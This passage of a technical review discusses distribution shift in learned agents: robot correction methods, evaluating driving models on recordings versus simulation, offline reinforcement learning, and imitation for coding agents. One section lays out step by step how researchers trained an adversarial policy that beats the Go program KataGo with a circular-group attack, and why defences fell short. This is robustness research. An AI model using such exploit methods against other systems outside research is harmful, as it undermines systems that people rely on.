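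The data depend on when the person steps in. If they wait until the gripper has knocked over a cup, the robot learns how to deal with a fallen cup but not how to avoid knocking it over. But the recordings will be much like ordinary demonstrations if the person intervenes at the slightest deviation. The method also doesn't identify which of the robot's earlier actions caused the trouble.

Corrections can also repeat problems in the original data. Zeng and colleagues ran three rounds of HG-DAgger on their furniture task, adding 40 corrections per round. The corrections reduced basic failures such as missed insertions. But policies trained on expert demonstrations with pauses and repeated movements still got stuck repeatedly aligning a table leg, because the corrections contained the same pauses and repetitions. With only two frames of memory, the policies could not track how often they had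 already tried.

### Corrections in current robot models

Robot companies now combine human takeovers with reinforcement learning. *π*0.6* (2025), a paper by the company Physical Intelligence, describes a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The training method, RECAP, works as follows:

1. Train a general model on a large collection of recorded robot behaviour.
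2. Let robots attempt a particular task by themselves, with people taking over to correct some of the mistakes.
3. Train a value function to estimate how well the task is likely to go from each situation. Use it to estimate each action's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation.
4. Retrain the model on demonstrations, corrections and the robots' own attempts, with the advantage as an extra input. In use, set this input to request good actions.
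5. Repeat with the improved model.

This addresses a weakness of HG-DAgger, because an action that leads to a spill can get a low advantage even if the person takes over only after the spill. The robot can also learn from its own successes, including ones that are better than the demonstrations.

On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. Robots using the model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes for a factory and made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Part of the throughput gain probably comes from speed, since halving a failure rate of 20%, for example, would by itself raise the number of successes by only an eighth. The reported gains are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed compared with practice and the value function.

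RECAP updates the model between batches of robot data, not after every action. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this lets developers test each new version on a physical robot before they collect the next batch. The review recommends that developers report the robot's success rate along with how often it recovers from failures and how often a person has to intervene. The success rate alone doesn't show whether a robot that finishes 90% of its tasks rarely slips or slips often and recovers.

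## Self-driving cars: tests on recordings and tests in motion

Developers can let a robot arm try a task hundreds of times because when it fails, it usually only drops or spills something. A self-driving car may kill someone when it fails, so developers usually test a new driving model on recorded trips first. But a model can do well on these open-loop tests and still crash in every trial once it controls a simulated car. Since 2018, researchers have measured how closely the results of the two kinds of test agree and looked for recorded data that better predicts how a model will drive.

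### How a recording scores a driver

In a typical open-loop test, the model receives camera images from one moment of a recorded trip and plans where the car should be over the next few seconds. Its score is the distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached, averaged over many moments. Some tests compare steering angles instead.

An average of this kind can give very different mistakes the same score. Suppose two models drive at 10 metres per second and are always one degree off the correct direction. The first alternates between left and right ten times a second and stays within two centimetres of its path. The second always errs to the left, so it drifts about 17 centimetres sideways every second and is 1.7 metres off its path after ten seconds, unless it steers back. Both get the same score, and the test can't show whether the second would steer back, because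 the car in the recording stays on the human's path.

The distance score also doesn't account for what is around the car. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a model that moves into the left or the right lane of a motorway. Both moves may be equally far from what the human did, but one of the lanes may have a car in it.

### Forty-five models in two simulated towns

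Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, a driving simulator. They varied the cameras, the depth of the network, the training method and the amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours. They scored each network up to 11 times during training, both on recordings and by its success in 25 trips to a destination. The trips took place in a town and weather that the networks had not trained on.

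The table gives the correlation between error on recordings and success in driving, ignoring the sign. A value of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the models that scored worst on recordings.

| Recordings | Measure of steering error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera | Mean squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, with disturbed steering | Mean squared error | 0.54 |
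| Front camera and two side cameras | Mean squared error | 0.77 |
| Front camera | Mean absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera | Wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images resemble what a car sees when it has turned away from its path. Adding these images to the test improved it more than any change in how errors were counted. For comparison, two measures of actual driving, the success rate and the distance between infractions, also had a correlation of 0.77 with each other. Adding up errors over consecutive steps, which would separate the two drivers in the one-degree example, did no better than the plain absolute error.

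Two of the networks had similar errors on recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief error at a junction hardly changes the average error over hours of driving. The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert program controlled the accelerator and brake, so the experiment did not test many other ways to fail.

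Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with 82 models that also controlled their speed, on 36 longer and more demanding CARLA routes. The measure that had a correlation of 0.65 in the 2018 study had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score used here, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions. The best older measure reached 0.61. Aich and colleagues raised this to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors where the model was uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much its outputs varied. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure because it combines several kinds of error with tuned weights.

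### Good scores without a camera

A driving model can score well on some recordings without camera images. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested such a model, a small network that received the car's past path and speed. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, its average distance error was about 20% lower than that of models that used cameras.

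In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the car's past path from the inputs because a human driver had produced it. Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's current speed, acceleration and heading, and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two leading camera-based models. The table shows averages over plans one, two and three seconds ahead.

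| Model | Distance error (m) | Collisions (%) | Hits road edge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| UniAD without the car's own motion | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |

VAD's error rose by only nine centimetres when Li and colleagues replaced all its images with blanks, but it rose to over three metres when they halved the speed it received. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where carrying on as before is usually right. The human driver has also already slowed down for whatever lies ahead, so the car's speed contains information about the road that a model driving by itself doesn't get.

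Li and colleagues added the last column because the usual measures ignore the edge of the road, and Ego-MLP and UniAD do score differently on it. It also shows a side effect of UniAD's optional step, which adjusts planned paths to avoid other vehicles. The step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised contact with the road edge from 1.72% to 7.83%.

These results are stronger evidence against nuScenes and its usual measures than against all tests on recordings. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) makes this argument, and tests of single components support it. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the scores of 16 object detectors on fixed data correlated highly with how well a car drove using them. A detector's task is similar to an ordinary classifier's, and a separate planner does the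 driving.

### Copying the last action

Copying the previous action can keep a car braking after one mistaken touch of the brake, but it can also raise a model's score on recordings. Suppose a human driver makes ten decisions a second and, in one minute, brakes once for three seconds. A model that always repeats the driver's last action is wrong only when the braking starts and when it ends, so it gets 598 of 600 decisions right. Another model watches the road but brakes and releases half a second late, so it gets 590 right. On the road, the second model stops a little late, while the first never brakes, because it now repeats its own last action instead of the driver's and it starts out not braking.

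*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a learner can mistake something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. In the paper's example, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. With the dashboard covered, the network has to detect pedestrians instead.

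De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same demonstrations in five simulated tasks. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. The networks with this extra information performed worse. They needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra number predicted unseen expert actions better but earned less reward. De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's results from a realistic driving game. A model given the car's past path predicted the recordings better than one without it, but it drove about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions, though the number of collisions varied widely.

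De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. They train one network that works with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. This took tens of runs in the two simplest tasks. Asking an expert instead of measuring reward also worked in those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it failed in the Atari games. They did not try the remedy on realistic driving.

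A driving network can have a similar fault even if it receives no record of the car's past actions. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks that received one camera image and the car's current speed. In the training data, a car standing at a red light is almost always still standing a moment later. The network therefore learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, and once the car has stopped, it may not start again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the *inertia problem*. A test on recordings barely detects it, because staying still is correct for nearly every image of a stationary car.

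More recordings don't necessarily help, since most extra hours show the same few simple situations. Codevilla and colleagues found that performance in new surroundings could fall as the training set grew. They reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visible cues such as a clear road or a green light. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a later model with a separate stage for deciding whether to stop or go, but it still occasionally got stuck at traffic lights. The fault is worst on empty roads, because moving traffic changes a stuck car's view and can get it going again.

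### ChauffeurNet: synthetic disturbances

Waymo, the self-driving car company, dealt with both copying and drift in its ChauffeurNet model (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), which it trained on about 60 days of human driving. Other software first turns the sensor data into a simple top-down map showing the road, the route, the traffic lights and a box for each vehicle. ChauffeurNet uses this map, rather than camera images, to plan the next two seconds of driving.

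Bansal and colleagues expected the model to copy its past motion. It might, for example, stop at a stop sign only if the car was already slowing down, and so never stop when it drove by itself. They therefore hid the past motion in half of the training examples. They then added three things to plain behaviour cloning:

1. **Disturbed paths.** They moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original path. This extends the idea of ALVINN's shifted images, and a map is easier to redraw than a photograph.
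2. **Penalties for bad outcomes.** Extra terms in the loss penalise overlap with other vehicles or with areas off the road. Some disturbed paths run into parked cars or over the kerb, so the model gets examples of accidents that the recordings lack.
3. **Less imitation.** In a random half of the examples, they switched off the terms that reward copying the human and kept only the others.

All versions could follow a lane and stop at signs and red lights in simulation, but they differed in harder situations. Bansal and colleagues ran each of these in 20 variations. When the car started off-centre and at an angle on the approach to a bend, plain cloning never recovered, cloning with added disturbed paths recovered in half the cases, and the full model always recovered. When a parked car blocked part of the road, the full model hit it in 10% of runs, while every other version did so about half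 the time. But behind a slow car, the full model twice tried to pass too aggressively and touched the edge of the road, and a version that simply gave imitation less weight did better. The full model also drove a real car, although Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional planning software.

On 10,000 ordinary recorded examples, plain cloning had a smaller distance error than the full model. A developer relying on that test would have chosen plain cloning, which never recovered. But on recordings with disturbed paths, plain cloning had larger errors than the version trained with disturbances. The test was more useful once its data included positions away from the human's path, as it was with the side cameras in CARLA.

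### Simulators built from drawings and from recordings

There are now standard closed-loop tests. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes one of them, Bench2Drive, as the default for models that drive directly from sensor data. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, each built around a difficult situation. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle.

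Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* to see which tests on recordings predict the driving score. For seven models, the rank correlation between distance error and driving score was −0.36. Smaller errors tended to go with better driving, as expected, but with only seven models, such a weak relation could easily be chance. UniAD had the smallest distance error and the second-lowest driving score.

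A test called NAVSIM did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight models. In NAVSIM's first version, the model plans once from a recorded view, and a simple simulation carries out the plan for four seconds. The score depends on whether the car would hit something, leave the road or make progress, not on its distance from the human driver's path. The model never receives the result of its plan as input, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes this as an open-loop test.

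The two rankings differed in places. SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because two models with lower progress scores overtook SafeDrive. Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo result in which error on recordings predicted failures in motion well, as long as all the models had the same basic design. Recorded tests may therefore be more useful for comparing versions of one model than for comparing different designs.

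CARLA's streets are computer graphics, which look different from real streets. Newer simulators reconstruct real streets from recordings. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes AlpaSim as tracking the simulated car's position and rendering what its cameras would see from there, even if the recording car never went there. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) tested four kinds of driving model in 501 such scenes for 20 seconds each. The models ranked the same by number of incidents when a generative model replaced the reconstruction as the source of images. This agreement doesn't show that either source matches a real road. The cars also stayed close to the recorded paths, where reconstruction is easiest.

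### Pseudo-simulation

Running a simulator step by step is slow, and each image has to wait for the previous action. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, avoid this by rendering a set of possible later views before the test begins. NAVSIM's second version uses their method, which works as follows:

1. The model receives a real recorded view and plans four seconds of driving. A simple simulation carries out the plan and gives it a score, s₁.
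2. The model then receives synthetic views from around the place where the human driver was after those four seconds. They lie up to two metres to either side, in steps of half a metre, and at various distances along the road.
3. From each view, the model plans another four seconds, which get a score of their own.
4. A view at distance d from the end of the model's first plan gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The weighted average of the scores from step 3 is s₂.
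5. The final score is s₁ × s₂.

A model that scores 0.9 at first and 0.6 from the later views gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 overall. Small values of σ² worked best, so the views closest to where the model was heading count most. If the model drifts to the left, the test mainly measures how well it drives from there.

Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation scores with full closed-loop simulation for 83 planners, some learned and some rule-based. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a test with only the first stage. The pseudo-simulation correlation stayed above 0.85 with only a quarter of the synthetic views. Distance error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results. An eight-second simulation needs 80 planner decisions, while pseudo-simulation needs about 13, which can run in parallel.

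The planners in this comparison read the positions of roads and vehicles directly from the simulator, so the figure of 0.89 doesn't test the synthetic images. Cao and colleagues tested those separately with a camera-based model, which scored 62.3 out of 100 on real views, 61.0 on synthetic copies of the same views, and 44.2 on synthetic views from the later, displaced positions. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar situations, not from flaws in the images.

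Current models still perform poorly in such situations. On the public leaderboard in March 2026, the best model without access to the simulator's internal data scored 54.5. Its plans stayed in lane in 95% of the original scenes and 56% of the displaced ones, though some of the decline is probably unavoidable when a car starts two metres off its path. The test covers only eight seconds and one round of displacement, so a car that never restarts at a green light, or one that drifts a little further every minute, could still pass.

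### Traffic that does not respond

Even a perfect picture of the street doesn't show what other drivers would do. The simplest method is to replay their recorded movements, as in the AlpaSim tests of *Lao Siji* (2026), an adaptation of the open-source driving system openpilot. Replayed movements are realistic only while the tested car does roughly what the recording car did. If the tested car brakes earlier, the car behind may drive into it, and if it edges into a gap, the other cars won't make room. *DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that also replays traffic, lists this lack of reaction as its main limitation.

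In Cao and colleagues' tests, other vehicles react by following a fixed rule to keep a safe distance from the car in front. But these vehicles stick to the centre of their lanes, and pedestrians still follow the recording. Learned traffic models produce more varied behaviour and also make mistakes. In *AutoWorld* (2026), a new traffic model had a collision rate of 8.1%, compared with 23.9% for the next-best method. When simulated cars crash this often through their own errors, it can be hard to tell whether a collision was the tested car's fault.

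Realism is also hard to score. Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic rewards behaviour that matches recorded driving, even where the recordings contain errors. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise made a human-driven car appear to hit the edge of the road. A simulated driver that avoided the edge got a much lower score than one that was more likely to hit it.

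Evidence from real roads is scarce. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict how a car performs outside simulation. Aich and colleagues tried their measure on small remote-controlled vehicles. It worked well on short staged scenes, but on longer routes it predicted the driving score less well than a plain average error did. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares a real drive with its reconstruction, but only on one 450-metre street in Munich.

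## Game-playing agents: unfamiliar states after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent usually trains on states it reached itself, which avoids the mismatch in behaviour cloning between the expert's states and the learner's. But the agent still trains on only a small part of the states it could encounter, and most of those lie close to its usual route.

A skilled player's games contain few recoveries from mistakes. Game-playing agents usually explore during training by taking some random actions, but these rarely lead far from their usual play. If an agent acts at random in 1% of its steps, the chance that any given ten steps are all random is 1 in 10^20. Its data therefore contains practically no positions that only a long series of blunders would produce.

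The data also change as the agent improves. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) uses the standard Atari set-up, in which an agent plays for 200 million steps but at any moment learns only from the latest million. The awkward positions it reached as a beginner soon drop out of this window, and later training can overwrite what the network had learned about them, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*.

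### One filled line in Amidar

In the Atari game Amidar, the player walks along a grid of lines and scores points the first time it covers each segment. Touching any of five enemies ends the game. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a copy of the game in which they could change any detail, and trained a *deep Q-network* to play it (*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Such a network estimates the *value* of each action, which is the total future reward if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy. The agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

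Witty and colleagues tested the trained agent in states that play can reach but the agent doesn't usually visit. They let it play for 100 to 900 steps and then forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions, or they had it take over a game that a person or a differently trained agent had begun. They also tested it on boards that can't occur at the start of a real game, with some segments already filled, an enemy further along its path or the player in a different place.

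In one example, filling one of the 88 segments before play began cut the agent's score to about a tenth, even though the change brought the agent closer to finishing the level. On boards like this, the agent mostly stood still and often failed to cover even one segment. The altered game wasn't much harder in itself, since an agent trained on boards with filled segments earned 77% of the ordinary score.

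In ordinary games, the agent's value estimates had small errors and were too low about as often as too high. In unfamiliar states, it consistently overestimated value, and it scored worst where it overestimated most. It also scored worst in the states its network represented as most different from those in training.

The tenfold loss shows how narrow the agent's skill was, but not how much the agent would lose through its own mistakes, because no mistake could have produced that board. In the reachable states, games lasted longer and the overestimates were smaller. Amidar is also an extreme case because every game starts from the same position and the enemies follow a fixed timetable, so a policy can score well by learning something close to a single route.

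### Overrated actions in a fixed log

An agent that is still learning can correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action and seeing what happens, but not if it has only a log of past experience. Developers often want to train from logs because trial and error with a robot or a patient is expensive or dangerous. Training this way is called *offline* or *batch* reinforcement learning. Unlike behaviour cloning, it uses the recorded rewards to try to do better than whoever produced the log.

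Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) identified this problem in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and called it *extrapolation error*. The network has to give every action a value, including actions that aren't in the log, and its estimates for those can be far off. The following example, with made-up numbers, shows a kart approaching a bend.

| Action | Times in the log | True value | Estimated value |
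|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 500 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Hold speed | 50 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Turn sharply right | 0 | 1 | 9.5 |

The learner chooses the sharp turn because it has the highest estimate. If the learner is actually driving the kart, the kart falls off the track and collects a total reward of 1. Suppose each experience moves the estimate halfway towards the result. One fall then lowers it from 9.5 to 5.25, and the kart brakes next time. If the learner has only the log, nothing lowers the estimate, because the log has no record of the sharp turn, however many times the learner goes through it.

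This can happen even if the network's estimates are correct on average. Suppose ten untried actions each have a true value of 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate is 9, which is above the estimate for braking. Choosing the action with the highest estimate therefore tends to select one that the network has overrated.

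The error also spreads to states that the log covers well. Q-learning, the usual method, updates the value of an action towards

reward + γ × (highest estimated value in the next state),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. If driving up to the bend earns a reward of 1, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, the learner values that road at 1 + 9.5 = 10.5, although its true value is 1 + 8 = 9. It will then prefer this road to another that is really worth 10, even if the log contains hundreds of trips along both.

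Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with three kinds of data. The first was a log of a million steps from an agent's entire training, with a lot of random noise in its actions for variety. The second was a log of a million steps from a trained expert. The third was a growing log from which two agents learned at the same time, though only one of them acted. In all three tests, the agent that learned without acting did much worse than the one that produced the data, and with the shared log this happened in every trial. With the expert's log, the learner soon switched to actions the expert hadn't taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. Simple cloning comes close to the expert on similar tasks such as Walker2d, so the log contained enough information to act well.

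Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, *batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), restricts the learner to actions similar to those in the log. One network learns which actions are typical in each state and proposes a few, another adjusts them slightly, and the learner picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ also trains two value networks and relies mainly on the lower estimate, which makes unfamiliar states less attractive. They prove that, in tasks with a finite number of states and no randomness, a simplified version does at least as well as the policy that produced the log when it starts from a state in the log.

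*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested a version of BCQ on Atari logs that each came from a single policy. BCQ did better than the earlier methods, which had scored below both the policy that made the log and an agent that learned by playing. But a learner that stays close to its log can't discover good actions that the log doesn't contain.

### A passive copy of an active agent

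Ostrovski and colleagues extended the shared-log test to 57 Atari games. They modelled the test on a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

In the Atari version, two deep Q-networks of the same design start from different random weights and train on the same data in the same order. The active network plays the game and produces the data, while the passive one plays only when researchers test it. The passive network generally failed to learn from data that were enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the networks' highest-valued actions differed in over 75% of the states that the active agent visited. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the action the active agent would choose, but much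 less so for the alternatives, which seldom appeared in the data.

The different starting weights were not the main cause. In another version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent, copied it exactly and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy kept learning from those games. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from the same policy it started with.

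Each round of training on the usual actions also slightly shifts the network's estimates for the unusual ones. Eventually the estimate for an unusual action rises above the estimate for the usual one, and the copy starts to choose the unusual action. An agent that plays for itself would then collect experience of that action and correct the estimate. The copy instead learns from the play of the frozen original, which rarely takes that action, so it gets almost no data to correct the estimate. The copy's mistakes also lead it to new states, which its data cover even less.

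Overestimates that spread through the Q-learning update make this worse but aren't the root cause. When the passive network used the active network's estimates in its updates, it stopped overestimating relative to the active network, but most of the performance gap remained. Ostrovski and colleagues also trained the frozen agent's copy to predict the rewards that followed each recorded action, which doesn't involve estimating later values. It predicted these rewards well, but it still misjudged the rare actions, and its play collapsed just as badly.

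The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive network's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. The gap also shrank when the active agent took more random actions, which put more alternative actions into the data. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, made no real difference.

Acting for itself thus seems to help an agent mainly by producing data on the actions it currently overrates. Another result supports this reading. Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to reproduce the active network's outputs, including its values for alternative actions. The gap became far smaller, and closed completely in some games, even though the passive network did not play.

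Pong was among the few games where the passive agent did well. The game has only three actions, and in most states a wrong action does no lasting damage, so its recoverability u, in the terms used for DAgger, is small.

### KataGo and the circular group

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, and it searches through possible continuations before each move. Programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*, and at about 64 or more visits per move, KataGo plays better than any human.

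Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent specifically to beat it:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo and had a new network with random weights play against it.
2. The new network trained only on its own moves, so that it learned to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it.
3. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
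4. It began against an early, weak version of KataGo, then faced stronger versions, and finally versions that searched more.

Wang and colleagues' first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. They blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and trained a second opponent against the patched program.

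The second opponent leads KataGo to build a chain of stones that forms a closed loop, then slowly surrounds the loop and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The opponent won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training this opponent took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

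Amateurs can beat this opponent, so it didn't win by playing good Go. People can also learn its method. The game records in *Human games* show Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, beating a top KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games on a public server. He also beat the program after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a strong player almost certain to win.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's creator David Wu has suggested that Go programs have trouble judging such loops, which are normally very rare. Self-play gives a program on-policy data only for games against itself, and the same policy reaches different states against a different opponent. The shift is therefore partly external, because the opponent is new, but KataGo's own moves build the loop that it then fails to defend.

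### Broader training and different networks

Varying the starting states helped in Amidar. Witty and colleagues trained one agent that took 50 random actions at the start of every training game. It did better than the ordinary agent in every test, and it scored nearly twice as much on the altered boards and in games that people had started. When an enemy had moved along its path, the agent's score was close to that of an agent trained on exactly that change. Training the ordinary agent for longer raised its normal score but made it slightly worse in unfamiliar states.

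KataGo's developers tried a more targeted version of the same idea. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where an opponent was already carrying out the circular attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon lost nearly all its games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new KataGo, it started winning again with a slightly different loop.

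In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and built two defences of their own. For the first, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn to beat each other over nine rounds, with KataGo playing 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won with a circular attack.

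| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with added positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more added positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

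The rows can't be used to rank the defences fairly, because the attackers had different amounts of training, but they do show that none of the defences was enough. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. An attacker could get it to give away two stones for no benefit. That attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

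Training against attackers made new attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat every attacker it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The loops that beat the defended program differed from earlier ones in details that matter little to a human defender, such as the size of the group inside. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular loops without learning the general rule that an amateur picks up quickly.

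Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since two very different kinds of network have it. A program that trains only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in all its own games but fails in others. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might discover strategies that exploit such failures, without anyone having to look for them.

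The evidence on network design is mixed. In *ResTNet* (2024), a network that alternates the kind of layer KataGo uses with transformer layers greatly reduced the circular attack's success rate from an average of about 70%. The test used an existing attacker, though, and the KataGo results show that an attacker can adapt. In the passive-copy experiments, wider networks reduced the gap between the active and passive agents on simple control tasks, while deeper networks increased it. In Amidar, halving the size of some layers improved play in unfamiliar states.

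More data also has a limited effect if it comes from a log. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent a longer stretch of the active agent's history, but this mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. They point out, however, that Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues trained strong Atari players in 2020 on logs of 200 million steps that covered an agent's entire training. Such a log contains the mistakes of many earlier versions of the agent, so it covers far more alternatives than a million recent steps.

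KataGo switched to a transformer design in 2026. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play and fewer misjudgements in complicated fights, but doesn't mention circular groups. Greater strength is weak evidence that the problem is gone, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the attack first worked. In August 2026, the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately foolish way, even with a nine-stone handicap. The Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), gives no games against a current network to support this.

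In July 2026, the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo won a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. He had a two-stone head start and apparently didn't use the circular attack, so his win is little evidence of how KataGo handles unfamiliar states.

Broader training is difficult partly because finding the states to train on takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an approach that needs less computing power because it searches directly for situations in which a given agent plays badly, without training a new opponent. Tseng and colleagues argue that finding attacks faster would let developers train against many more of them, and that a Go program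 might become fully robust with a large enough collection.

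## Software-engineering agents: correcting language models in the states they reach

Developers of language-model agents rely heavily on behaviour cloning. To get a small, cheap model that can fix software bugs, they record everything a stronger model (the *teacher*) does while fixing thousands of bugs, and train the small model (the *student*) on the recordings. Like a cloned driver, the student can reach states that the recordings hardly cover.

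A bug-fixing task starts with the code of a real program and a description of a fault. In each turn, the agent writes its reasoning and a command, such as one to open a file, change a line or run a script, and then receives the command's output. It finishes by submitting a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch counts as correct if the patched code passes a set of tests.

The main experiments all use SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 such tasks from open-source projects. Leading models now solve nearly all of them. On Vals AI's leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had solved 97.0% of the tasks by September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen the tasks or their solutions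 in training. The students in these experiments are far weaker, and most solve between 20% and 40% of the tasks. The benchmark is still useful for comparing several ways of training the same student.

### The whole history is the state

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, print one run almost in full. The task was to fix a bug in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. The program didn't skip the files a user had told it to skip when the file patterns came as a list instead of a single piece of text. The student, a model with 32 billion parameters, soon opened the right file. It then spent nearly all of its 29 turns reading three files 50 lines at a time, returning to two of them after reaching the end, and made no changes. The teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took over, read the rest of the file the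 student had been reading, and found two places where the program didn't accept a list. It wrote a script to reproduce the bug, fixed the code and ran the project's tests, which passed.

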